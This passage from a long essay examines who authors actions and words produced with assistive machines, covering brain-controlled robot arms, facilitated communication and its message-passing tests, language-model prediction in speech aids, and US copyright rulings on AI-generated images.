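*red to blue = (99 ÷ 1) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 42 to 1*

So it picks up the red block. After a "red" reading the odds are 231 to 1, and it picks up the red block again, so she gets the red block whichever block she wants.

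A result is sensitive to a person's wishes if it would have been different had she wanted something different. When signals are noisy, sensitivity is a matter of degree. One measure is the chance that the machine picks red when she wants red, minus the chance that it picks red when she wants blue. That gives 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points with the even prior and 100 − 100 = 0 with the lopsided one.

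If her habits continue, the insensitive machine will bring the right block 99% of the time, while the machine that follows her signal will do so 70% of the time. An engineer who counted only successful deliveries would choose the insensitive machine, even though it doesn't respond to her signal. She would notice the difference on the one day in a hundred when she wanted blue and it brought her usual block.

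The machine can use her habits without overriding her. If each reading is independent of the last, six "blue" readings in a row are enough to overturn the 99 to 1 prior. A designer could therefore make the machine wait for more readings before it acts, but this would slow every movement.

Both of these machines make the entire movement, so the difference between them lies in their share of the choice. A person can also supply most of the motion while the machine makes the whole choice. Suppose the blocks stand 30 centimetres ahead, a little to either side, and the decoder can read "forward" but not "left" or "right". The arm's motion is nine-tenths Nadia's command and one-tenth the machine's. Nadia's command is 10 centimetres per second straight ahead, and the machine's has the same forward speed plus 1 centimetre per second toward the red block. After three seconds the arm has travelled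 30 centimetres forward and 3 millimetres toward the red block, and the gripper closes on that block because it is the nearest.

A cap on the machine's share, like the one in Belsare and colleagues' system, therefore doesn't by itself protect the user's choice. If authorship depends on who makes the choices that matter, lifting a block can be Nadia's act even if the machine does all the moving, and it can also not be hers even if the machine does very little.

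### When the machine does all the moving

Some recent systems leave the whole movement to the machine. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026), 18 healthy participants used a robotic arm to drink from a mug, put a spoon in a drawer and put a plate in an oven. Each participant looked at an object for three seconds, then imagined pushing with the left arm to choose "Place" or pulling with the right to choose "Use". An AI model that controls robots then moved the robotic arm, and participants succeeded at nearly all the tasks.

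Before the arm moved, the headset displayed the decoded command for five seconds. If it was wrong, the participant looked away, and the system sent the opposite command. Because there were only two possible commands, this lets the result closely follow her wishes even if the decoder is poor. Her gaze might then determine the final command instead of the brain signal, but it would still be her choice.

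Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *NI-ACT*, tested sensitivity more directly. They took earlier recordings from electrodes in the brains of monkeys reaching for targets, and used them to tell a simulated robotic arm which of three cubes to grasp. The system read the brain signal once, and a separate program then guided the arm using a camera. While training that program, the researchers demonstrated every arrangement of cubes three times, with a different cube as the target each time, so the scene gave no clue about which cube to choose. This amounts to an even prior.

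With the original signals, the arm went to the intended cube in all 30 test scenes and lifted it in 27. The researchers then replaced each signal with one recorded when the monkey was reaching in another direction, and changed nothing else. In 14 scenes, the new signal pointed at an empty spot. In the other 16, the arm lifted the newly indicated cube 13 times, lifted nothing three times, and never lifted the original one. This is good evidence that the signal determined which cube the arm lifted, but nobody was controlling the arm live, and the monkeys knew nothing about it.

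Unlike in an ordinary reach, a person using the same design could not change her mind halfway or correct a wrong target, because the system reads the signal only once. Her choice would determine the result, but she would not guide the movement in Frankfurt's sense.

### A device that never steps in

Harry Frankfurt, who proposed this account of guidance, also devised a case that poses a problem for sensitivity. In "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969), he imagined that a man called Black wants Jones to do something. Black could make Jones do it, for instance by manipulating his brain, but will intervene only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for the act although he could not have done otherwise. Later philosophers often replaced Black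 with a device in Jones's brain.

It seems just as clear that the act was Jones's own. Yet if he had wanted something else, Black would have made sure that the same thing happened. So a test that counts an act as someone's own only if different wishes would have changed the result gives the wrong answer here.

A similar device could be fitted to Nadia's arm. The machine uses an even prior and follows her signal, but it has an extra component that would switch the target to red if the arm were about to pick up blue. She wants red, the decoder reports "red", and the arm picks up the red block, so the extra component never runs. She would have got the red block anyway, as with the 99 to 1 prior, but here it is much more natural to say that she picked it up.

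The usual reply to such cases is that only the process that actually ran matters. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed this idea in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), asking whether the mechanism that produced an act would have responded to different reasons. In Nadia's case, if we disconnect the unused component, a "blue" reading would have produced the blue block, so the process was sensitive to her wishes. The machine with the lopsided prior has no unused component to disconnect, because its prior was part of the calculation that chose the block. With that prior in place, a "blue" reading would still have produced the red block.

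A defender of that machine could answer that Nadia's signal was part of the calculation too. On most days she wants red, the decoder reports "red", and that reading would have been enough on its own if the prior had been even. When two people push a car that either could have moved alone, both of them have pushed it. So Nadia may have contributed. But someone who pushes a car alongside a person strong enough to overpower her if she pushed the other way does not decide which way it goes.

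Frankfurt's case also matters for ordinary safety features. Zhang and colleagues' arm has limits that stop it from getting too close to the user. These limits restrict what she can do with the arm, but if she never reaches them, she is no less the author of what it does.

### Acting without moving

A machine that responds perfectly to what a person wants might still leave her with no action of her own. Suppose a future interface detects that Nadia is thirsty and a robotic arm brings her water. The arm would have stayed still if she had not been thirsty, so the result depends on what she wants, but being thirsty is not something she does. This case would be closer to that of an assistant that sends an angry message because it predicts that its user will send one. By contrast, someone who deliberately imagines pulling with her right arm to get a drink has done something, much as if she had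 pressed a button.

In "Doing Things with Thoughts" (2019), Steffen Steinert, Christoph Bublitz and colleagues distinguished brain-computer interfaces in which people deliberately produce a signal from passive ones, which monitor brain activity without the person trying to command anything. Producing a signal deliberately fits most philosophical theories of action fairly well, even though the person's body may be completely still. It fits legal definitions of action less well, because they often require a willed movement of the body. Under a literal reading of those definitions, a paralysed woman who used a robotic arm to hit someone would not have acted.

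Stephen Rainey, Hannah Maslen and Julian Savulescu argued in "When Thinking is Doing" (2020) that the law should broaden its definition of action and treat most acts through brain-computer interfaces as ordinary acts. They made an exception for problems of control, because people cannot always control the brain states that a device responds to or foresee what the device will do. Someone might therefore deserve a different moral judgement for what her robotic arm did than for the same movement of a natural arm.

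Li and colleagues' results show how this could happen. In one test they used only the half-second of brain activity before the monkey's cue to move, when it already knew the target. This was enough to bring the robot to the intended cube in 29 of 30 scenes, and in 20 of those it lifted the cube. Reading activity this early would make the arm respond faster for a paralysed user. But people sometimes prepare to do something and then change their minds. If Nadia got ready to grab a hot pan and then decided against it, an arm that acted on her preparation would grab it anyway. Her brain activity would have caused the movement and determined its target, even though she had not decided to touch the pan.

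### The feeling of control

One could ask users whether they were in control. Psychologists ask such questions to measure the sense of agency, which is the experience of controlling one's actions and their effects. They also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the gap between the two as shorter if they pressed the key voluntarily. Many researchers have taken a shorter judged gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

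Early experiments suggested that automation weakens the sense of agency. In "I Did That!" (2012), David Coyle and colleagues had people aim a mouse pointer at targets while a computer gave varying amounts of help. Intentional binding persisted with mild assistance but fell once the help passed a certain level, even though people were still moving the mouse themselves. In "Automation Technology and Sense of Control" (2012), Bruno Berberian and colleagues had participants supervise a simulated aircraft and keep it clear of other traffic at four levels of automation. As automation increased, both intentional binding and participants' ratings of their own control declined.

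In a newer experiment with brain-controlled robots, *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) found, by contrast, that participants reported the weakest sense of agency at the lowest level of automation, where they did most of the work themselves. Thirty healthy adults used the robots to prepare a meal in a simulated kitchen. At the lowest level, they steered the robot with their eyes, looked at an object to select it, and chose an action by imagining a movement. At the middle level, they picked a destination and the robot drove there by itself. At the highest, they chose a food or drink and the robot did everything else.

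The probable reason is that things went wrong more often at the lowest level. The decoding was noisy, and after a failed grasp participants had to select the object and imagine the movement again, while at the highest level the robot kept trying. Douglas and colleagues warn that their findings apply to this particular combination of devices. Still, their participants seem to have felt in control when they got what they had asked for, even if they had asked for very little. The highest level also gave them fewer choices, because it restricted them to meals and sequences of actions the researchers had set up beforehand.

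Intentional binding is not a safe substitute for asking people. In *Intentional binding decreases during learning*, Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard (2025) ran four experiments in which people learned when to act. Binding fell as they learned, though only under certain kinds of feedback, and getting better at an act does not make a person less its author. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that binding matched the sense of agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer, the case relevant here.

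Direct questions also have problems. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* distinguishes the immediate feeling of agency from a person's later judgement that she was the one who acted, which also depends on her beliefs and the context. Beliefs and context can mislead her. In Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley's "Apparent Mental Causation" (1999), a participant and a researcher's accomplice moved a cursor together over pictures of small objects. Sometimes the accomplice forced the cursor to stop at one of them. If the participant had heard the object's name through headphones just beforehand, she was more inclined to say that she had meant to stop there.

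The machine with the 99 to 1 prior would mislead Nadia through this weakness, even if nobody intended it to. On 99 days out of 100, she wants the red block, concentrates on it and watches the arm pick it up. She would probably feel fully in control, more than she would with the machine that follows her signal and gets it wrong three times in ten. To find out which machine lets her choose, someone would have to ask her to pick the blue block without telling the machine, and see what the arm does. Researchers have used a similar method, known as message-passing, to test facilitated communication.

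## Who authors the words from a communication aid

Researchers devised that method in the early 1990s to test facilitated communication, in which a helper, called a facilitator, supports the disabled person's hand or arm and might interfere with the typing. Rosemary Crossley, an Australian teacher, had developed the technique for people with autism, cerebral palsy and other conditions that make speech difficult. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, a defence of the technique, explains that facilitators were supposed to withdraw their support as the typist improved. Some people who had never spoken seemed to type meaningful sentences and even long reports.

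### The message-passing test

Watching a pair type doesn't reveal who is choosing the letters, because their hands move together. A message-passing test gets around this by controlling what each of them knows:

1. The tester puts up a screen so that neither person can see what the other is looking at.
2. The disabled person sees a picture of an everyday object, such as a cup.
3. The facilitator sees the same picture, a different one or none.
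4. The pair type the name of the object that the disabled person saw.
5. Someone else compares the typed answer with both pictures.

| Facilitator saw | Typed answer | What it tells us |
|---|---|---|
| A cup | "cup" | Nothing, because either person could have supplied the word |
| A shoe, or nothing | "cup" | The disabled person supplied the word |
| A shoe | "shoe" | The facilitator supplied the word |
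| A shoe, or nothing | An unrelated word or a jumble of letters | The message did not get through, for whatever reason |

Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues ran one of the first American tests of facilitated communication, at a centre for disabled people in New York State. The researchers expected to find evidence that it worked, according to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an article on a website run by critics of the method. They chose nine facilitators who firmly believed in it and 12 autistic people, nine of whom seemed to type full sentences or hold long conversations. "An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication" (1993) reported that in 180 trials, nobody typed a clearly correct name for a picture that only the disabled person had seen. Some answers instead named the picture the facilitator had seen.

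Other teams got similar results. *Controlled Studies*, a list on the same website, includes a 1995 experiment with 22 disabled people in which at most two of 192 answers could have come from them. In a 2014 Finnish study of 11 pairs, the answers were right when the facilitator knew them, but only three were even partly right when the facilitator didn't know them or couldn't see the keyboard. A few results are less clear. In one study, two of eight people seemed to pass some messages, though the researchers could not rule out other explanations.

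*Facilitated communication and authorship* (Schlosser and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the experiments and found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018* (Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, 2018) then screened 134 newer papers and kept 18, none of which tested authorship. Fifteen were commentaries, and three were interview-based studies that assumed the disabled person was the author. Several of these reviewers also wrote ASHA's position statement, so the reviews and the statement are not independent of each other, but the experiments behind them came from many different teams.

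### Why sincere helpers were wrong

There is little reason to think the facilitators were lying. Those in Wheeler's study told their clients beforehand that the aim was to show others that the method was real, and were devastated by the results. *Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003) compares facilitators to the trainer of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer questions by tapping a hoof. The trainer unknowingly cued Hans by leaning forward when someone asked a question and straightening up when Hans had tapped enough times. He denied doing this even after someone explained it to him.

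Wegner and colleagues thought that facilitators make two separate mistakes, letting their own knowledge into the answer and then crediting the answer to someone else. To study the first mistake, they asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. The students got 82% of the easy questions right, although random answers would have averaged 50%.

In one experiment, 19 students rested their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, with a partner's fingers on top. The students had to sense which key the partner wanted to press. The partner, who was working with the researchers, heard no questions. The students still got 87% of the easy questions right, and on average they gave the partner 36% of the credit for the answers. In a follow-up experiment, students who had watched a film that made facilitated communication look effective gave the partner 41% of the credit, while those who had watched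 a film debunking it gave 24%.

*Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response* (1998) describes a closer imitation of the real method. Forty students learned facilitated communication from a commercial training video, then used it with an actor who they thought was disabled and unable to speak. All of them credited her with at least part of what they typed, and most credited her with all of it. Yet 89% had typed information that they had been told and that she mostly did not know.

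In Wegner's earlier cursor experiment, people claimed a movement that someone else had made. Facilitators make the opposite mistake and attribute their own movements to the client, probably for a similar reason. People judge who did something partly by who they think could have done it, so a facilitator who is convinced that her client can write tends to experience the writing as his.

### The objection that testing disrupts communication

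Defenders of the method argue that tests make disabled people anxious, so someone who types well at home may fail in front of researchers. Anxiety could explain silence, nonsense or wrong answers. But it doesn't explain why a pair would type "shoe" when a screen hid the shoe from everyone but the facilitator.

Researchers also tried to reduce the pressure of being tested. In one 1995 study on the critics' list, familiar pairs worked in a natural setting and the researchers stopped whenever someone seemed anxious, but the pairs produced no valid messages. In a 1996 case study, a person who passed no messages through facilitated communication answered every question correctly by handing over pictures, so being tested was not the obstacle, at least for that person.

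Defenders of facilitated communication have looked for other kinds of evidence. In *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021) used motion sensors to argue that one user was contributing to the typing, though they accept that most controlled studies failed to confirm authorship. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* makes a similar argument from the style of the writing. Both could be right that the disabled person contributes something, but as with Nadia's arm, one party can supply much of the movement while the other chooses where it goes. Differences in style might also come from a facilitator who writes differently for each client, as a novelist does for each character.

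### Letterboards

In two newer methods, the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper holds up a board of letters and encourages the disabled person to point to them. The helper usually doesn't touch the person's hand, so she can't push it toward a letter. She could still move the board slightly or give a cue with her voice or posture, as Clever Hans's trainer cued the horse without touching it.

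There is much less evidence about these methods. Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate, and Variants*, found no study that met their criteria for a test of authorship. They had found 5,856 studies that mentioned the methods, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. This doesn't show that the helpers are writing the messages, but the reviewers recommend that nobody use the methods until someone has tested them, which is reasonable given what happened with facilitated communication.

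The best-known evidence for letterboards comes from Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia. In 2020, he and his colleagues tracked the eyes of nine autistic letterboard users and found that they usually looked at a letter about half a second before pointing to it. This suggests that they were aiming at the letters and not just letting their hands drift. But a person following a cue might also look before pointing, so the finding doesn't rule out unintentional cues from a helper. Jaswal avoided message-passing tests because an unfamiliar setting might make participants anxious. Katharine Beals, a critic quoted in The Transmitter, asked why the same concern didn't apply to the eye-tracking headgear.

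Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026), in *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing to nonspeaking autistic people*, called for more research but not for more message-passing studies. Beals, Hemsley and colleagues (2026) replied with the letter *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication*, and Jaswal's group answered with *Independent typers exist*. If someone who began with a helper now types alone, we have no reason to doubt that she writes what she types now, and ASHA explicitly excludes independent typing from its objections. But her typing alone now would not show that she wrote what she typed with a helper, or that people who still need a helper are writing their own messages. David Amaral, the journal editor who invited the commentary, thinks that a minority may benefit from these methods. He considers message-passing a "very reasonable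 strategy" for identifying them, if researchers test enough people.

Most professional bodies still oppose these methods. In May 2026, AAIDD again adopted its position against facilitated communication and the Rapid Prompting Method. The National Autism Center (2026) issued a statement in June that also covers Spelling to Communicate. The Autism National Committee is the only national organisation that AAIDD lists as a supporter. However, the methods have gained political support. In January 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed several of their advocates to the federal autism committee.

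### Facilitated messages in court

Courts have had to decide how to treat facilitated messages, partly because some messages accused relatives of abuse. In one case listed by critics, a father had to live away from his son for six months. Tests then showed that the son answered correctly only when the facilitator knew the answer. In *Matter of Luz P.* (1993), a New York appeals court compared the facilitator to an interpreter and allowed for what was in effect a message-passing test, in which the child would answer questions the facilitator hadn't heard.

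The best-known criminal case is *State of New Jersey v. Marjorie Anna Stubblefield* (2017), decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey. Stubblefield, a professor at Rutgers University, began working in 2009 with a man the court called D.J., who had cerebral palsy and did not speak. His mother and brother were his legal guardians. In 2011, Stubblefield told them that she and D.J. were in love and had had sex. D.J. seemed to agree in messages that she helped him type. Her defence was that D.J. had the mental capacity to consent, but a jury convicted her of aggravated sexual assault, and the judge sentenced her to 12 years in prison.

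The trial judge had excluded facilitated communication as scientific evidence, since New Jersey required such evidence to be generally accepted by scientists in the field. Stubblefield did not challenge this on appeal, but argued that the judge had also excluded evidence that didn't depend on the method. The appeals court agreed, and in June 2017 it reversed her convictions and ordered a new trial.

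The most important evidence was an assessment by Crossley, the inventor of the method. During 12 hours of video-recorded sessions with D.J., she scored his answers to 45 questions, and he got 43 right. She testified that she did not support his hand for any of them, though she held the device on which he chose his answers. The trial judge thought she might have moved it and kept the assessment from the jury. The appeals court held that the jury should have watched the relevant parts of the video and decided for itself. It also held that a student who had helped D.J. follow a university course should have been allowed to describe what she saw of his abilities.

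The trial judge had also excluded the printed answers from a test the family had devised. D.J.'s brother asked who "Georgia" was, thinking that D.J. knew and Stubblefield didn't. With Stubblefield's help, D.J. typed: "John, Georgia in high school worked for mom." The brother considered this wrong because Georgia was his aunt's sister, but Stubblefield considered it right because Georgia had looked after D.J. when he was of high-school age. Testers who use pictures avoid this problem because they know beforehand what would count as a correct answer. The appeals court ruled that the jury could see the printout as evidence of what the pair had typed, whether or not it was true.

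The ruling therefore protected the defendant's right to put her case to a jury but did not endorse facilitated communication. No second jury heard the evidence. In 2018, Stubblefield pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, and the judge sentenced her to time served.

### When a language model helps with the words

Many people who can't speak use devices that need no human helper. Some type with an eye tracker and have the device read the text aloud. This is slow, so designers have added language models that predict what people are likely to say. Those predictions can influence a message much as a facilitator's expectations can.

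The simplest AI feature in a communication aid is word prediction, which suggests the next word for the user to accept or ignore. With SpeakFaster, which Shanqing Cai and colleagues at Google described in 2024, the user types only the first letter of each word, and a language model uses these letters and the conversation so far to suggest whole sentences. If none is right, the user can spell out a key word or replace a wrong one. Two people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, typed 29% to 60% faster with SpeakFaster than without it.

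The same initials can stand for sentences with opposite meanings. Suppose Omar, who has ALS, types "idwtgt" on a similar device when his carer suggests a trip to the day centre. The letters fit both "I do want to go today" and "I don't want to go today". If the model has learned that people usually accept invitations, it may put the acceptance at the top of the list.

Other programs suggest a whole reply before the user has typed anything. Bradford Smith, who has ALS, controls a computer through a brain implant made by Neuralink. In 2025, he told *MIT Technology Review* about a chat program that listens to a conversation, suggests replies using the language model Grok and speaks the one he picks in a copy of his old voice. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith picked the program's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots. He made the joke in the same sense as anyone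 who repeats a good line, but he didn't think of it.

Speech implants record brain activity while a person tries to speak. A decoder estimates which sounds she is attempting, and a language model helps turn these into words. In "A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis" (2023), Francis Willett and colleagues reported that their system, with a 125,000-word vocabulary, got 23.8% of words wrong. When they reanalysed the same brain recordings with a better language model, the error rate fell to 17.4%, an improvement that came entirely from better guesses about what people tend to say.

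The same guesses can override what someone is trying to say. Suppose Omar has an implant and, to make his nurse laugh, tries to say "bring me the bill". His brain signals favour "bill" over "pill" by 5 to 1. But the language model considers "pill" 50 times more likely in a hospital, so by Bayes' rule the odds are:

*pill to bill = (50 ÷ 1) × (1 ÷ 5) = 10 to 1*

The device says "bring me the pill". If his signals had favoured "bill" by 200 to 1, "bill" would have come out ahead by 4 to 1. So a language model does the most harm when the signal is weak and the message is unusual, as jokes, refusals and changes of mind often are. The mistake is also hard to notice. The nurse would have asked him to repeat a garbled word, but "bring me the pill" sounds like something he might well say.

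### Three safeguards

One safeguard is to let the user pick from several options. If Omar can reliably select what he wants, his choice shows that he preferred one sentence to the others on the list, but not that the sentence expresses what he had in mind, which may not have been on the list. A "none of these" option helps, but only if choosing it doesn't delay him so much that he settles for something close enough.

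Another is to let him reject or correct a sentence before the device speaks it. If he reads "I do want to go today" and confirms it, he has adopted the sentence even if the model wrote all of it. If he doesn't object, this proves little unless he had enough time and could object easily. He also needs to confirm the sentence through a channel that the language model doesn't influence, such as an eye movement toward a "yes" button. Wheeler's study faced a similar risk, because all 12 disabled participants consented through facilitated typing, and their facilitators may have been the ones agreeing. The researchers sensibly asked parents, guardians or a committee for permission as well.

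The remaining safeguard is to test the device with messages that are given to the user but not to the device. Researchers who work on implants routinely do this by showing the user a sentence and comparing it with the output. Such a test can prove that the user's messages get through and measure how often they do. Including unlikely sentences makes it a better test of authorship, since a language model could predict many ordinary ones from a weak signal.

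A good test result doesn't prove that any particular sentence is right. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that a man with ALS could communicate through an implant with 97.5% of words correct. If errors are independent, about one in five of his eight-word sentences would contain a mistake. Confirming each sentence catches individual mistakes but doesn't show whether the confirmation is reliable. It would make sense to require both a tested device and a separate confirmation for a decision about surgery or a will, while picking from a list is probably enough for a chat about the weather.

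None of these safeguards ensures that the user meant to speak. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues found that implants in the brain's movement areas can pick up some of the words people say silently to themselves. They proposed keeping the device off until the user thinks of a password, which their system recognised more than 98% of the time. If a device spoke Omar's private thought about his nurse, it might get his words exactly right, but he would not have said them to her.

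### Speed, fidelity and what users want

Every correction takes time, and people who use these devices already communicate more slowly than most people speak. The man in Card's study managed about 32 words a minute, while most people speak at around 150. By the time Omar has corrected "pill" to "bill", the nurse may have left the room. If the device waits for him to approve every word, he remains the author of each sentence but may be unable to take part in the conversation.

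The same man also tried a system without a language model. Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues (2025) turned his brain signals directly into sound, almost instantly. He could stress particular words, say made-up ones and sing simple tunes, but listeners understood only about 60% of his words. Language models make speech easier to understand partly by removing whatever is statistically unlikely, including some things that a speaker might have wanted to keep.

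People who use communication aids seem to want both speed and control. In "The Less I Type, the Better" (2023), Stephanie Valencia and colleagues had 12 of them try a language model that extended short replies, answered questions about their lives and turned a few words into requests. The participants thought it could save them time and effort, but also wanted the phrases to reflect their own style and preferences. The study was small, and other users may have different priorities.

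One way to satisfy both wishes is to let users change the amount of help as they go. Omar might let the model finish his sentences when he orders lunch, but turn it off when he argues with his brother. The user should make this choice, since a carer might prefer the fast setting for her own convenience. The user also needs a way to change the setting that doesn't depend on the model to interpret what he wants.

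## Who authors a work made with AI

Omar's device may choose a word or a sentence for him, but an image generator can choose nearly everything in a picture from a single typed line. Registering the copyright in such a picture in the United States requires naming its author, so officials and judges there have had to decide how much a person must contribute to count as the author.

### The human authorship rule

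American copyright protects only what a human has authored. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule by trying to register a picture and naming his software, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2025. The judges pointed out that copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and that an author's widow or children can inherit some of the rights. These provisions make little sense if the author is a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

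Thaler's case was unusually simple because he had told the Copyright Office that the software worked on its own. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* explains that the appeals court did not decide when someone who contributes to an AI-generated work can be its author.

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), the Copyright Office takes the view that prompts alone don't make someone an author, because with present technology they give the user too little control. The user supplies an idea, and the system chooses the expression, meaning the particular words, lines or notes that copyright protects.

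To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt didn't mention the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the system determined them. It also added a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, the cat looked very different.

The second cat is weaker evidence than it seems, because some image generators let a user fix the random starting point, and the same prompt then produces almost the same picture each time. The user would know what to expect but still wouldn't have chosen the cat's breed. The Office accepts that control matters more than predictability. Jackson Pollock couldn't foresee where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and the number of layers, and moved his own body to apply the paint.

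The Office took its standard from disputes between people. In one, a man had a printer redraw a set of maps to his exact instructions. The court held that he was the author because the printer's work was only "rote or mechanical transcription". Using an image generator is much closer to a second case, in which a charity commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions. The courts held that suggestions alone did not make the charity an author.

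### Selecting, arranging and editing

A person can add authorship after the machine has finished. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the artist Kris Kashtanova wrote the text and generated the pictures with Midjourney, a program that makes images from prompts. The U.S. Copyright Office protected the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Kashtanova later made a hand drawing of a face surrounded by roses and had an AI system turn it into a realistic image. The Office protected the parts of the drawing still visible in that image, such as the outline of the face, but not the lighting or the three-dimensional lips.

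Editing can also be enough for authorship. Midjourney, for example, lets users mark one area of a picture and replace a path through a meadow with a stream. The US Copyright Office thinks such tools can let people control individual elements, though it judges each case separately. Picking one finished image from several does not count. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared this to going to a gallery to find a painting of an elephant at sunset, which does not make the visitor the painter.

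### Randy Travis's new song

Some people told the U.S. Copyright Office that protecting AI-generated work would help disabled people create. The Office replied that the uses they described were assistive and that the law already allowed them. It applies the same distinction to everyone, and later described it as whether AI "is enhancing human expression or is the source of the expressive choices" (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025).

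The US Copyright Office gives the example of Randy Travis, a country singer who has had limited speech since a stroke. Another singer, James Dupré, recorded "Where That Came From" (2024). An AI model trained on Travis's old recordings then converted Dupré's voice into Travis's, while keeping Dupré's phrasing, rhythm and changes in volume. The Office registered the recording because people had made the expressive choices and the model had only helped to carry them out.

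Travis's team used the model because of his stroke, but the registration didn't depend on the stroke, and the Office didn't find that Travis had sung the song. Copyright requires a human author, and Dupré and the rest of the team were human. Attribution also depends on which person did what. Travis supervised the development of the model and supplied the sound of the voice, so it is fair to call this a Randy Travis record, although Dupré did most of the singing.

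### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen is asking a federal court in Colorado to recognise him as the author of an image he made largely by prompting Midjourney. The image, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won an art prize at a state fair in 2022. Allen says he entered prompts at least 624 times, describing elements such as the scene, tone, colours and composition. Midjourney produced four images each time. He chose one, asked for variations, chose again and retouched the result in Photoshop. In a motion covered by IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he argued that this process made him the author.

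The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compared Allen to a collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. It argued that the number of attempts was irrelevant because American copyright doesn't reward effort. It also cited Midjourney's advice to users that the program would randomise whatever they left out, and that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. A single prompt, "celadon owl pitcher", had produced twelve quite different pitchers.

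Allen refused to reveal his prompts, saying it would be like explaining a magic trick. His case was harder to assess because nobody could check how closely the picture followed his instructions.

Choosing from hundreds of attempts also gives a person only limited control. At four images per prompt, Allen would have seen 2,496 images from his 624 prompts. Picking one of them decides no more than twelve yes-or-no questions could, since 2¹² is 4,096. A detailed picture of an opera scene involves far more than twelve visual decisions. His prompts must have settled some of the others, and he presumably learned from each failure what to type next. But the brief pointed out that nothing in the record showed the first 623 prompts affecting how Midjourney processed the 624th. Each time, he could only accept the whole image or try again.

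The picture therefore depended on what Allen wanted, but only in broad terms. He would have got a sea battle if he had wanted one, but to get a slightly different fold in a singer's dress, he would have had to keep trying until one happened to appear.

The two sides agree that Allen's retouching added new authorship. The Copyright Office would probably have registered his own contributions if he had disclaimed the image Midjourney generated, but he wanted to register the whole picture. The case was still pending in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). A ruling may not settle much about newer systems, because the government says the case doesn't concern models released since early 2025, which let people revise an image through successive instructions.

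### The comparison with photography

Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen has compared his use of AI to using a camera. The comparison goes back to *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), in which a printing company copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde. The company argued that the photograph had no author because a machine had made it. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen his costume, arranged the light and evoked his expression.

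This gives Allen a reasonable argument. Photographers don't choose every leaf in a landscape, and a tourist who points her phone at a sunset makes very few decisions. If she can be the author of her photograph, it seems odd that someone who spent weeks refining an image can't be its author.

The government answers that photographers own only what they contribute. *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013) concerned a photograph of a father carrying his daughter outside a church. An appeals court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church. Similarly, the tourist does not own the sunset, though she may own her framing of it.

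That answer works well for copyright and also helps with attribution. People don't credit the tourist with designing the sunset, because they know it was already there. Viewers of Allen's picture are more likely to assume that someone designed the costumes and architecture, which are probably much of what they admire. If the system supplied them, calling Allen the author gives him credit for choices he did not make.

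Allen also cited a law article claiming that Sarony left the staging and the camera to assistants. The government called this claim irrelevant because the Supreme Court had not considered it, but it matters for attribution. If the article is right, either the assistants deserve much of the credit or someone can author a picture by directing other people closely enough.

The Beijing Internet Court, by contrast, recognized a prompter as the author in *Li v. Liu* (2023). Li had made an image with the program Stable Diffusion, using more than 150 prompts and then adjusting the result. The court held that these choices reflected his "intellectual achievements" and personal expression. Allen reported many more prompts, so the number of prompts can't explain the different outcomes. The Beijing court looked for Li's personality in the process of making the image, whereas the American officials considered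 who had determined its visible details. The Chinese ruling doesn't bind other courts.

If a computer generated a work that had no human author, Britain's copyright act of 1988 treated whoever made the necessary arrangements as its author. This is a workable way to identify an owner, but that person may have made none of the work.

### Inventors and the complete idea

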